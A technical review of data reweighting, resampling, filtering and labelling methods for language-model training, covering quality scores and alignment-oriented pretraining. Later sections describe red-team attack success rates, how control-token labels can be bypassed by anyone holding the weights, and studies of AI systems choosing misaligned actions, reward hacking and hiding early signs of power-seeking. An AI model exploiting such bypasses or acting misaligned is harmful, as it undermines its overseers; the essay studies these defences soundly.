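*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* clips each example's weight, w, to between 0.25 and 4. An example scores high when a separate model can use what the robot saw and did to identify the outcome that followed. The paper proves that clipping limits how far the training distribution can drift, whatever the scores are. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is the average of log(w/Z) under the new distribution, where Z is the average weight under the original. Since w is at most 4 and Z is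 at least 0.25, the divergence cannot exceed log 16, or 2.77 nats. By the same argument, no data source's share of training can grow or shrink by more than a factor of 16.

This bound can be tightened. The divergence is largest when every weight is at either the upper or lower limit, and the worst such mixture gives only 0.87 nats. By a similar calculation, the effective share is at least 22%.

The ablations suggest that clipping was essential to the method. With clipping, the robot succeeded on 97.8% of trials in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and 55.6% in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Without it, success fell to 95.5% and 49.1%, below the 97.5% and 54.3% that the same model reached with uniform weights, because a small fraction of examples got weights above 10, which caused gradient spikes and periodic swings in the loss. RoboCasa's 1,200 trials give each success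 rate a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 1.3-point gain over uniform weights could be chance, but the 6.5-point drop from removing clipping is hard to explain that way.

Fixed limits also make the zero point of the scores matter. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change an ordinary tilt, but it can push most of the weights past a fixed ceiling. Something like this seems to have happened in the robot experiments. Average scores settled between about 2.8 and 3.8, and β fell from 1.5 to about 1.2. Even a score of 2.8 at β = 1.5 gives a raw weight of 6.5, well above the ceiling of 4. By the end of training on LIBERO, much of the data had weights near the ceiling and only a small fraction had weights near the floor, so the clipped tilt acted much like a soft filter against the worst examples. A developer who wants to preserve distinctions among good examples should divide the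 weights by their average before clipping them.

### Mixing with uniform weights

Mixing replaces each weight w with 1 + α(w − 1), where α is between 0 and 1. If the weights average 1, the model trains on α times the tilted distribution plus 1 − α times the base distribution. Every document therefore keeps at least 1 − α of its original share. This may help if the scorer rates some text the model needs too low, but it also keeps some of the text the developer wanted to remove.

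Raising the temperature keeps the weights more even than mixing does. With normally distributed scores and σ = 1, mixing a tilt at τ = 0.5 half and half with uniform weights raises the average score by 1.0 and leaves an effective share of 6.9%. A plain tilt at τ = 1 gives the same rise with an effective share of 37%. Mixing shrinks the largest weights only by the factor α, while a higher temperature shrinks them exponentially.

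*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* includes α in its formula and suggests that intermediate values may help with smaller or noisier datasets, but its experiments test only 0 and 1. The formula mixes weights that may not average 1. If they average 3, setting α to 0.5 produces a blend that is 75% tilted.

### Normalising within a batch

Training processes documents in batches, and the exact normaliser Z for the whole corpus may be unknown or may change as the scorer learns. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) describes two ways to normalise a weighted average. Dividing by Z gives an unbiased estimate, while dividing by the sum of the sampled weights doesn't require knowing Z. Many training methods use the second option in each batch, which gives every batch the same total weight and keeps the size of the updates steady.

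The drawback is that each document is weighted only against the others in its batch, so a mediocre document in a poor batch can get as much weight as an excellent one in a good batch. With the four documents in random batches of two at τ = 1, their shares of training, averaged over all possible pairs, are 43, 31, 19 and 7%, compared with 64, 24, 9 and 3% for the true tilt. The batch shares are roughly what τ = 2 would give. In batches of one, the weight cancels and the tilt disappears. Larger batches reduce the bias, as does estimating Z from a large sample of the corpus and using that value throughout. Subtracting a baseline from the scores for each prompt, a common step in reward-weighted fine-tuning, is another way to even out the weights.

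### Rescaling the update

A developer can also keep the relative weights unchanged and take smaller steps when the weights are uneven. Gong and colleagues do this when fine-tuning language models on long worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They weight each token by an exponential of how much training on it should reduce the overall loss, then multiply the update by √(V_u/V_q), where V_u is the variance of the update under uniform weights and V_q is its variance under the tilted weights.

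If the tokens' scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this factor is the square root of the effective share. At a share of 37%, the step shrinks to 61% of its full size. If one token out of 3,155 (the average solution length in one of their mathematics datasets) has all the weight, the step shrinks to about 2%. The relative weights within a solution stay the same, but batches with uneven weights contribute less to training overall.

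Under sharply peaked weights, the loss of a 4-billion-parameter model spiked repeatedly without rescaling but fell smoothly with it. The comparison includes only loss curves, so we can't tell from it whether the spikes harmed the finished model. Averaged over all the benchmarks and four main models, the full method scored 31.0, against 29.0 for ordinary fine-tuning and 30.0 for the best competing method, but on an 8-billion-parameter model it roughly tied with ordinary fine-tuning. These averages also combine the effects of the token weights and the rescaling. Gong and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that already adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, so rescaling by a constant factor would have changed little. Any benefit from rescaling must have come mainly from the factor's variation between batches.

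### Splitting a tilt into steps

Since successive tilts add up, n tilts at a temperature of nτ can replace one at τ. This keeps the weights more even only if each new round starts with fresh samples from the distribution that the previous round produced. On a fixed dataset, the weights from the n tilts multiply to give the same weights as the single tilt. With normal scores and σ = 1, a single tilt at τ = 0.5 raises the average score by 2.0 and has an effective share of 1.8%. Four tilts at τ = 2 together raise the average by the same amount, and each has an effective share of 78%.

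During fine-tuning, the model can generate the fresh samples itself. Pretraining has no such source, because new documents from the web would follow the base distribution and need the full weight again.

*Discrete Tilt Matching* applies the idea to diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill it in gradually. The model generates samples, a reward function scores them, and training moves the model one step of size h, using weights of exp(h × reward). In one test, the model had to find paths through a maze and got more reward for staying away from the centre. With the same computing budget, steps of 2.5 gave higher rewards and more varied paths than steps of 7.5, which made the model produce a few nearly identical paths.

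The small steps worked well only with a control variate, a correction that reduces noise without changing the optimum. The model learns from each generated token with weight w − 1 instead of w, and from its own previous prediction with weight 1. That prediction is the average of what the model would generate, so it replaces many noisy samples. The correction leaves the optimum unchanged only if the previous model represents its own distribution accurately.

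Steps can also be too small. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, the researchers tried steps of 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 on the same budget, and 6 worked best. They suggest that small steps let the errors of unfinished rounds accumulate, while large steps make each round too hard. They saw no instability from the weights at any of these sizes. The tuned model solved 81.3% of problems, up from 16.8%. On problems that need multiplication or division, it solved 2.8%, up from 2.0%, while a competing reinforcement learning method reduced the rate to zero.

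Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, tested much finer splits on a problem with a known answer, in which the tilt should move two clusters of points in a plane by 2 units. In theory, each step's approximation error falls with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps should halve the total error. But with 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps, the mean squared error in the clusters' position was 1.67, 2.20, 2.16 and 1.59, which is large for a shift of 2 units, while the running time grew from about one minute to eleven. The theory leaves out the error the network adds each time it learns from a finite sample (1,000 points per step here), which probably offset the benefit of finer steps. Neither experiment supports using as many steps as possible.

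### Weighting the loss or resampling the data

Scaling each document's loss by its weight gives the same expected gradient as resampling the documents by weight, but the variance of the individual gradients differs. If all the documents have gradients of the same size and the weights average 1, the mean squared gradient under loss weighting equals the one under resampling divided by the effective share. With normally distributed scores and σ = 1, this makes it 2.7 times as large at τ = 1 and 55 times as large at τ = 0.5.

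An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, show that the extra variance can push a one-parameter model out of a good minimum. The loss has a good minimum at 1 and a worse one at −1. The data contain two groups in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1, with targets of 0.4 and 0.6, so examples from the small group, which pull the parameter towards 1, get a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, a weighted run that started at 1.1 soon jumped to the worse minimum, while a resampled run that started at 2 settled near the good one. Their stability conditions imply that the good minimum is stable up to a learning rate of 2 with resampling but only 0.33 with weighting, a sixfold difference that matches the weight. In a second example, the weighted run eventually left the good minimum even at a learning rate of 0.12.

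They also trained small neural networks on real data. In predicting which bank customers would open a deposit account, resampling scored 0.952 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, weighting 0.931 and ordinary training 0.928. Resampling also had the lowest error in predicting house prices. Part of its advantage may come from extra updates, because duplicating the rarer group enlarges the dataset while the number of passes over it stays fixed.

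Resampling also saves computation. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a garment-folding robot that won the simulation round of a competition with 62 teams. During training, Larchenko sampled each video frame with probability proportional to exp(A), where A is the frame's advantage, clipped to between −2 and 2. Frames with low weights were almost never loaded, so they took up little decoding time or batch space. Some parts of the network estimated properties of the original data, such as the probability of success, so Larchenko weighted their losses by the inverse of the sampling probability to cancel the tilt. Larchenko reports no controlled comparison with loss weighting.

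Loss weighting is more convenient when scores change during training, since the weights can change in every batch without drawing a new sample. The model also sees each document equally often, whereas with resampling it sees a document with a weight of 50 fifty times as often. Resampling removes the noise from uneven steps, but it adds no new documents, so a low effective share remains a problem and the model may memorise repeated documents. Drawing without replacement prevents the repeats, but the selected text no longer follows the tilted distribution exactly.

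## Resampling documents before pretraining

To resample a pretraining corpus, a developer gives every document a score s, sets a token budget for the training run, and draws documents with probability proportional to exp(s/τ) until they fill the budget. The scores affect only which documents the model trains on, so the training code stays the same.

Scoring can take more compute than training. Wettig and colleagues spent 520 GPU hours rating their 260 billion tokens and 200 GPU hours training each model. Using that much compute on scoring makes sense if the developer reuses the ratings for many runs or trains a much larger model.

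### The Gumbel top-k trick

Drawing documents one at a time is slow, because the probabilities of the remaining documents change after every draw. The Gumbel top-k trick gives the same result in a single pass:

1. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1 for each document.
2. Give the document the key s/τ − log(−log U). The second term is random noise with what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
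3. Keep the k documents with the largest keys.

For the four documents with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, at τ = 1, random numbers of 0.3, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5 give noise terms of −0.19, −0.83, 1.50 and 0.37. The keys are then 1.81, 0.17, 1.50 and −0.63, so with k = 2 the developer keeps the first and third documents. Other random numbers can give other pairs, but the first document has the largest key 64% of the time, which is its share of the tilted distribution.

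The trick works because −log U behaves like the waiting time for a random event. Dividing it by exp(s/τ) gives the waiting time for an event with that rate, and the largest key belongs to the first event to happen. If the events are independent, each one's chance of being first is proportional to its rate. These waiting times are memoryless, so the same rule applies to the remaining events. The method doesn't require calculating the normaliser Z, and each machine can compute the keys for its own part of the corpus.

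### When the budget is a large part of the corpus

The trick draws without replacement, which Xie and colleagues prefer partly because it is statistically more efficient. But this means a document can appear at most once in the training set, however large its weight. If we draw two of the four documents, their chances of selection are 93, 70, 27 and 10%, so their average shares of the training set are 46, 35, 14 and 5%. The exact tilt would give them 64, 24, 9 and 3%. If we draw all four, each gets a 25% share and there is no tilt.

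Drawing without replacement from a large corpus selects a document of weight w with probability of about 1 − exp(−cw), where the budget determines c. This probability is nearly proportional to w when cw is small but levels off at 1. Suppose the ratings are normally distributed with unit variance and the budget is 30 billion of 260 billion tokens, as it was for Wettig and colleagues. The exact tilt raises the average rating by 0.50 at τ = 2 and by 1.00 at τ = 1, while drawing without replacement raises it by 0.46 and 0.87. With a budget of half the corpus, the rise at τ = 1 is only about 0.5. A developer can measure the shortfall by comparing the average score of the selected documents with the weighted average over the whole corpus. If the shortfall is large, lowering τ will make up some of it.

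### The QuRating experiments

Wettig and colleagues ran the fullest early test of the method. For each of QuRater's four ratings, they made three selections of 30 billion tokens, at τ = 1, at τ = 2 and by top-k, and trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter model on each for one pass.

They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on held-out text from the whole corpus. Lower perplexity is better. They also tested the models on ten tasks, most with a few worked examples in the prompt. Five tasks tested reading comprehension, three common sense and two knowledge. Each table cell gives perplexity, then average accuracy in percent.

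| Criterion | Top-k | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 10.59 / 46.7 | 9.08 / 46.7 | 8.91 / 46.7 |
| Facts and trivia | 10.56 / 45.8 | 9.08 / 46.2 | 8.91 / 46.2 |
| Required expertise | 11.54 / 43.9 | 9.11 / 45.3 | 8.93 / 46.0 |
| Writing style | 10.53 / 43.4 | 9.04 / 44.8 | 8.90 / 45.0 |

Uniform sampling gave a perplexity of 8.96 and an accuracy of 44.9%. All four criteria slightly improved perplexity at τ = 2, even though the training text no longer matched the test text. Top-k selection made perplexity much worse.

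For educational value, average accuracy was the same at all three strengths, but the effects varied widely between tasks. Top-k selection raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 57.5% to 66.6%, and on the harder ARC-Challenge from 27.6% to 34.6%. It lowered accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, from 68.6% to 66.4%, and slightly lowered both knowledge scores. At τ = 2, the two science scores rose by only about 3 points each, but all ten tasks improved. Selecting the text that demands the most expertise hurt common-sense accuracy more. PIQA fell to 57.8%, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, fell from 44.0% to 36.1%. Most of that loss disappeared at τ = 2.

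Top-k selection by facts and trivia raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 9.46 to 32.15, even though Wikipedia is full of facts and kept its usual share of the training data. This is probably because the Wikipedia part of the corpus includes many languages and the scorer favours English, so the highest-rated pages included little text in other languages. With resampling at τ = 2 instead, perplexity on Wikipedia was 9.61.

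A model trained on 45 billion uniformly sampled tokens reached an accuracy of 46.8%, so tilting towards educational value improved accuracy about as much as 50% more training. But the tilt reduced loss on held-out text by only about a tenth as much as the extra data did. The accuracy benefit seems to have survived fine-tuning. After both models had trained on 10,000 instructions and responses, GPT-4 preferred the tilted model's answers to the uniform model's in 57.3% of comparisons.

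Small differences in these results may be noise, since each accuracy comes from one training run. Two more models, trained on the uniform selection in order of rising and falling expertise, gained 0.6 and 0.5 points in accuracy. Opposite orders helped about equally, so a gain of half a point may mean little. Accuracy on two of the ten tasks, LogiQA and MMLU, is also close to the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.8-point gain from educational value is less likely to be noise because it appeared at all three strengths, but the 0.1-point gain from writing style is no evidence of an effect.

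Wettig and colleagues also reversed the ratings to favour the lowest-rated text. Training on the least educational documents lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, whereas tilting towards them at τ = 2 lowered it by 0.2. Judging by these tests, tilting at τ = 2 has a small effect.

### Why FIRE favoured top-k

Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sampling with FIRE, which combines the four ratings into one score. They selected 20 billion tokens from a pool of 627 billion and trained models of the same size. Top-k selection beat sampling, and among the sampled sets, a relatively small τ worked best.

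Their explanation is that the combined score picks more varied text. They plotted the top 1,000 documents under each method by meaning. Those chosen by a single rating tended to cluster, while those chosen by the combined score spread out. The explanation is plausible, because a score that doesn't favour one narrow kind of text can support a stronger tilt, but the only evidence is one plot.

The choice of tests may also have mattered. Xu and colleagues used eight of the ten tasks, leaving out the two knowledge tasks, and did not report perplexity. On those eight tasks, Wettig and colleagues' educational-value models average 54.8% with top-k and 54.4% at τ = 2, so top-k is slightly ahead there too. Top-k still scores lower for the other three criteria.

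Part of the disagreement about τ probably comes from how the scores are scaled. FIRE's score is a weighted sum of four win rates and falls between 0 and 2. If Xu and colleagues put this score straight into exp(s/τ), as their equation indicates, no document at τ = 2 could have more than 2.72 times the weight of another. With the unit-variance ratings that Wettig and colleagues used, a document two standard deviations above the average gets 7.4 times the weight of one two below it. The same τ would then produce a much weaker tilt in FIRE, which would help explain why smaller values worked better. This doesn't explain why top-k beat all the sampled sets, so the combined score may be good enough to justify strong selection. In a larger test, with a 3-billion-parameter model and 200 billion tokens, FIRE's selection scored 55.7%, against 54.1% for random text.

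### Later uses of temperature

Guo and colleagues sampled at τ = 1 for code and mathematics and τ = 0.5 for logic, then continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each selection. Compared with uniform sampling from the same sources, average accuracy rose from 44.2% to 53.9% on code, from 22.2% to 26.0% on mathematics and from 30.1% to 34.4% on logic. On mathematics and logic, uniform sampling left the model slightly worse than before the extra training, so the selection mattered more than the additional text. The gains were larger than in the QuRating experiments, perhaps because the scorer and the tests covered the same narrow subject. Guo and colleagues followed the QuRating paper in preferring sampling to top-k and did not compare temperatures.

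*Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes* (2026) compares temperatures, but for fine-tuning on instructions, with scores that estimate how useful each example is. At τ = 0.1, perplexity on test questions in sociology and anatomy fell faster early in training than at higher temperatures. According to the paper, a low temperature needs a reliable score, because otherwise training narrows to a few examples that the score overrates.

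Many developers still use hard filters for pretraining. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building training sets, keeps the top 10% of documents by classifier score. *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models, used a classifier's quality score to filter documents and to weight the ones that remained.

### GPT-3's soft filter

OpenAI had softened a quality filter with random noise before any of this work. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a classifier trained to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia and books, from raw web pages. The developers kept a web page if

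np.random.pareto(9) > 1 − score,

where the score is the classifier's output, between 0 and 1. They wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some unlike the curated text, and they chose the 9, called α, to match the distribution of scores on a curated set.

GPT-3's filter keeps a page if a random draw from NumPy's Pareto distribution, with α = 9, exceeds 1 − score. NumPy's version of the distribution starts at 0, and the probability that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^−α. (The textbook version starts at 1, so it would keep every page.) The filter therefore keeps a page with probability (2 − score)^−9, which is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. This probability equals exp(−9 log(2 − score)), so the filter is an exponential tilt with s = −log(2 − score) and τ = 1/9. Because it samples each page independently, it avoids the distortion of drawing a fixed number of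 pages without replacement.

The drawback of this filter is that α sets both the strength of the tilt and the amount of text that survives. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a public training corpus, used the same filter with α = 3 to get the amount of web text the corpus required. That kept 23.9% of documents, while α = 9 would have kept 6.0%. A developer who weights documents by exp(s/τ) and sets a token budget can choose the strength of the tilt and the amount of text separately.

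Xie and colleagues tested the GPT-3 filter on documents from the Pile. They trained small models to fill in masked words and fine-tuned them for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Models trained on the filter's soft selection averaged 79.9%, compared with 80.3% for random selection and 81.5% for the classifier's top-scoring documents. They suspect that the filter adds too much noise and that it had little left to remove because the Pile's web text had already been through it.

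### Resampling towards a target corpus

Instead of the soft filter, Xie and colleagues proposed DSIR, which weights documents by the density ratio r. With Wikipedia and books as the target, DSIR averaged 82.3% on GLUE when they sampled documents by weight and 81.4% when they took the documents with the highest weights (top-k). Top-k did better on another score in the same set of experiments.

DSIR did worse than uniform sampling in the QuRating experiments. Accuracy fell from 44.9% to 42.9% with Wikipedia as the target and to 43.8% with books, while perplexity rose to 10.67 and 11.00, respectively. Xu and colleagues also found DSIR worse than random selection for both targets. Wettig and colleagues argue that resemblance to a respected source is a crude measure of quality. In their main results, the books target gave the highest average common-sense score of any 30-billion-token selection,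 but it lowered the reading comprehension score by 3 points.

Document length probably contributed, because density ratios vary more among long texts. Xie and colleagues selected passages of about 128 words, while Wettig and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens. With sequences that long, a few can have such large weights that sampling becomes nearly the same as top-k, and DSIR's perplexities do fall within the range of the top-k results in the table. Dividing log r by a temperature well above 1 would make the weights more even.

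Estimating r for groups of similar texts also avoids the problem. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2025) sorts a web corpus into 260,000 clusters by meaning and samples each cluster as often as it occurs in a small target set. Every text in a cluster has the same weight, so a text's length does not inflate its weight. With ARC-Easy questions as the target, a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 71.2%, compared with 68.2% using a classifier threshold and 58.4% with no selection. A model specialised for medical papers predicted 97.3% of them better than the ordinary model did, but it was worse on 95.9% of the general corpus.

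### From quality to values

All these experiments scored documents for quality or relevance, not for honesty, abusiveness or any other value. The sampling method would work unchanged with an alignment score, but the temperatures may not transfer. At τ = 2, a document rated two standard deviations below the average still has 37% of an average document's weight. Keeping that much weight is harmless if the document is merely dull, and may be why perplexity stayed low. If the document is abusive, the developer probably wants a much lower weight. Using the log-probability that a document is acceptable as the score, with τ = 1, would achieve this.

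Fixing each source's share of the training data, as Wettig and colleagues did, also limits how much abuse the tilt can remove. If most of the abuse in a corpus comes from one forum, that forum keeps its full share, and the tilt can only shift weight toward its least abusive posts. The developer has to decide whether the forum's other content justifies keeping that share.

The amount of training text a developer needs may be the tightest limit on how far resampling can tilt a corpus. Wettig and colleagues could discard nearly nine-tenths of theirs, but a developer who needs most of the available text would have to repeat documents or weight the loss to get a strong tilt.

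Perplexity is also harder to interpret here than in the QuRating experiments, where a rise on the whole corpus was undesirable. A model trained away from abuse should get worse at predicting abuse, so part of any rise is intended. Measuring perplexity separately on acceptable and unacceptable text would distinguish the intended rise from the undesirable one.

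## Weighting, filtering, labelling or adding text

Resampling is one of several ways to use alignment scores. Suppose a forum thread contains an insult. A developer can give the insult less weight in training, delete it, or keep it but label it as bad and later prompt the model for good text. The developer can also leave the thread unchanged and add new documents that show the behaviour the model should learn.

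### Five objectives on the same data

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared weighting, filtering and labelling directly. They trained models with 124 million parameters, each on 3.32 billion tokens, for three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal data such as names and phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide. They gave a reward to each sentence of prose and each line of code. The toxicity reward is minus the probability, according to a classifier, that the text is toxic. The other two rewards are minus the number of personal details per character and minus the number of style violations per character.

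The table gives the loss for a sentence or line x with reward R, where m is the probability the model assigns to x given the preceding text.

| Objective | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −log m(x) |
| Filtering | −log m(x) if the document's average reward is above a threshold, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional training | −log m(label, x), with the label "good" if R reaches a threshold and "bad" otherwise |
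| Unlikelihood training | −log m(x) if R is above a threshold, otherwise −α Σ log(1 − m(token)) over the tokens of x |
| Reward-weighted regression | −exp(R/τ) log m(x) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | −exp((R − V)/τ) log m(token), summed over the tokens of x |

Under filtering, training repeats the remaining documents until it reaches the full token budget. Conditional training puts a label in front of almost every sentence or line, and the developer starts each generation with the "good" label. In advantage-weighted regression, V is the reward that the model predicts from the text so far. The model learns to predict this reward while it learns to predict the text.

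Unlikelihood training pushes down the probability of bad text, which no positive weight can do. Its penalty is heaviest on predictable tokens. With α = 1, a token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01. In an insult, the heaviest penalty may well fall on harmless words such as "you", because they are the most predictable.

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the scorer used in training. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. To estimate capability, they measured each model's KL divergence from a much larger model, GPT-3 for prose and Codex for code. Conditional training was best on both measures for toxicity, and no other objective beat it on both measures for the other two tasks, personal data and code style. Filtering came first or second on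 alignment in every task, but it lost the most capability on those two. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity well but did little on the other tasks. Both weighted methods improved alignment slightly and lost a lot of capability.

Divergence from GPT-3 favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, so standard tests are a useful check. Conditional training slightly beat ordinary training at predicting the last word of a passage, and of the alternative methods it came closest to ordinary training on the language-understanding tasks in GLUE. It did less well on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs, where filtering and both weighted methods matched or beat it.

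The ranking changed little when another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke bad output, building over ten rounds on those that had worked before. Conditional training and filtering were the most robust overall, while unlikelihood training was the most robust on toxicity and the least robust on personal data. Every model's output kept getting worse over the ten rounds, without levelling off.

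Labels also worked better the earlier they started. With labels throughout pretraining, the personal-data score was 0.0013 (lower is better). It was 0.0018 when the labels covered only the second half of training and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth.

### How strong was the tilt?

The published temperatures imply very mild weights, so these results are a weaker reason not to weight pretraining data than they seem. The table shows how much a bad example counts relative to a clean one. The values for advantage weighting are calculated with the same V for both examples.

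| Example | Reward | τ, reward-weighted | Relative weight | τ, advantage-weighted | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certainly toxic sentence | −1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| One personal detail in 50 characters | −0.02 | 10 | 0.998 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| One style violation in 40 characters | −0.025 | 10 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.98 |

On toxicity, no sentence had less than 0.37 times the weight of any other. A model that learned this tilt perfectly would still write any given toxic sentence at least 0.37 times as often as before in the same context. For samples of one sentence, average toxicity could therefore fall from 0.0141 to about 0.005 at best, well short of the 0.0011 from conditional training. (The bound is approximate for the real samples, which could contain several sentences and came from a sampling method that exaggerates differences in probability.)

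On personal data, reward-weighted regression at τ = 10 was effectively the same as ordinary training. τ would have to be about 0.004 to give the sentence in the table a relative weight of 0.01.

The labels were much stricter than the weights. The published threshold for toxicity is 0.00056, which must be a probability of toxicity because the rewards are never positive. So a sentence with a 5% probability of toxicity got the "bad" label in conditional training but kept 95% of its weight in reward-weighted regression. A single piece of personal data or a single code-style violation was also enough for a "bad" label.

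The weights also probably don't explain the loss of capability. If all weights lie between 0.37 and 1, the effective share of the data is at least 79%, whatever the mix of scores. For toxicity, the batch size is a more likely cause. Both weighted methods used batches of 1,024 sequences, compared with 64 for every other objective. On a fixed token budget, they therefore made a sixteenth as many updates, or about 3,200 instead of 51,000 if each sequence fills GPT-2's 1,024-token context. Reward-weighted regression used the same learning rate as ordinary training, and advantage-weighted regression only doubled it. Korbak and colleagues chose these settings separately for each objective, based on training loss.

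On personal data, reward-weighted regression had the same batch size and learning rate as ordinary training, so batch size can't be the explanation there. With weights this close to uniform, any large difference between the two methods would have to come from chance or an implementation detail.

Korbak and colleagues may not have tested a strong tilt. They picked each temperature for its results on alignment and divergence from GPT-3, but their tables list only the chosen values of 0.1, 1 and 10. If they also tried 0.1 on toxicity, a certainly toxic sentence would have had a relative weight of about 0.00005, and their choice of τ = 1 instead would count against strong weighting. On the other two tasks, even a temperature of 0.1 gives a mild tilt. The experiment therefore shows that weak weights do little, but provides almost no evidence about strong ones. A better test would use the log-probability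 that a sentence is clean as the score, which at τ = 1 would give a sentence with a 99% probability of toxicity a weight of 0.01.

### What a label leaves in the model

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes conditional training as imitating internet text conditioned on its alignment score. If a fixed threshold determines the label, a model that has learned the labelled data perfectly will generate the same distribution of text after a "good" label as a hard filter on sentences would produce. A developer could also assign labels at random, marking each sentence "good" with the probability that it is good. Text generated after a "good" label would then follow the log-probability tilt at τ = 1. Labelling can therefore aim at the same distributions as filtering and weighting, but the model also trains on the bad text and can learn grammar and facts from it.

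A model trained on labelled data also learns to write the bad text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) makes this objection to methods that steer a model with control tokens. Anyone who has the weights can supply the "bad" label or find another way around the "good" one. Labels therefore suit a developer who keeps the weights private and controls every prompt. For a model with public weights, filtering or strong weighting is safer because the model trains less on the bad text.

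### Replacing bad text instead of only removing it

Filtering also has a drawback, because a model that was never trained on harmful text may handle it badly. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5. They used a language model to rewrite documents scoring 1 to 3 with explanations of the risks. They turned those scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into articles on why the request was wrong. They then gave all the models the same kind of instruction tuning, including safety examples, and afterwards fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

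| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harm tags and tag-avoiding decoding | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues labelled harmful passages by scattering a warning token, or tag, through them. During generation, they discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token. Adding tags only during fine-tuning left attack success at about 30%. The last row changes the decoding as well as the data, so it overstates the effect of the tags alone. The comparison also did not include the raw corpus with refusals added, which would have shown whether removing the harmful originals helped.

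Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that training only on safe text gave the least safe base model under ordinary sampling. The two teams overlap and used the same datasets, so this is not independent confirmation. Sam and colleagues mainly varied when they added the rewritten text, refusals and tags to a run of 600 billion tokens. Under ordinary sampling, the safest base models came from starting 20% or 60% of the way through, but with tag-avoiding decoding it was best to start at the beginning.

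Rathi and Radford found that refusal training on medical questions worked better after filtering medical text by token, and worse after filtering it by document. They suggest that after token filtering, the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That would not help with toxicity, because toxic sentences consist largely of words that also appear in harmless ones.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

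Some desired behaviour is very rare in web text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how depictions of AI systems in training data affect a model that must itself act as an AI system. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on higher-quality data. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they removed most discussion of AI with a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They trained two more on unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices, and behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

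Each test question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents for the situations in 2,671 questions based on articles and held out 1,503 questions based on a textbook. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
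| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as only adding good ones. Weighting is unlikely to have had the same effect, because it can only repeat the few good examples already in a corpus.

The difference persisted after fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with aligned documents. Adding the documents late was nearly as effective. Among fine-tuned models, misalignment was 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% when 500 million tokens of them were added at the very end. Average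 accuracy on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 points, though some of that may be noise because each condition was run only once.

Readers of an early draft objected, among other things, that the documents resemble the test. There were about 2,800 aligned documents for each article question, so in their view the model had practically seen the answers. The textbook questions partly address this objection, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format.

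Another objection is that filtering with the blocklist removes most of the text from which a model can learn why people consider an AI's action good or bad. A model that has never read about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) may do it less at first. But if it discovers reward hacking during reinforcement learning, it may draw worse lessons from being rewarded for it.

A more basic doubt is that these interventions may not affect the kind of misalignment people worry about most. A capable agent could have reasons to seek power regardless of what it had read about AI, and training on good examples might only hide the early signs. Multiple-choice answers from small models can't show whether either is true.

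### Tests on larger models

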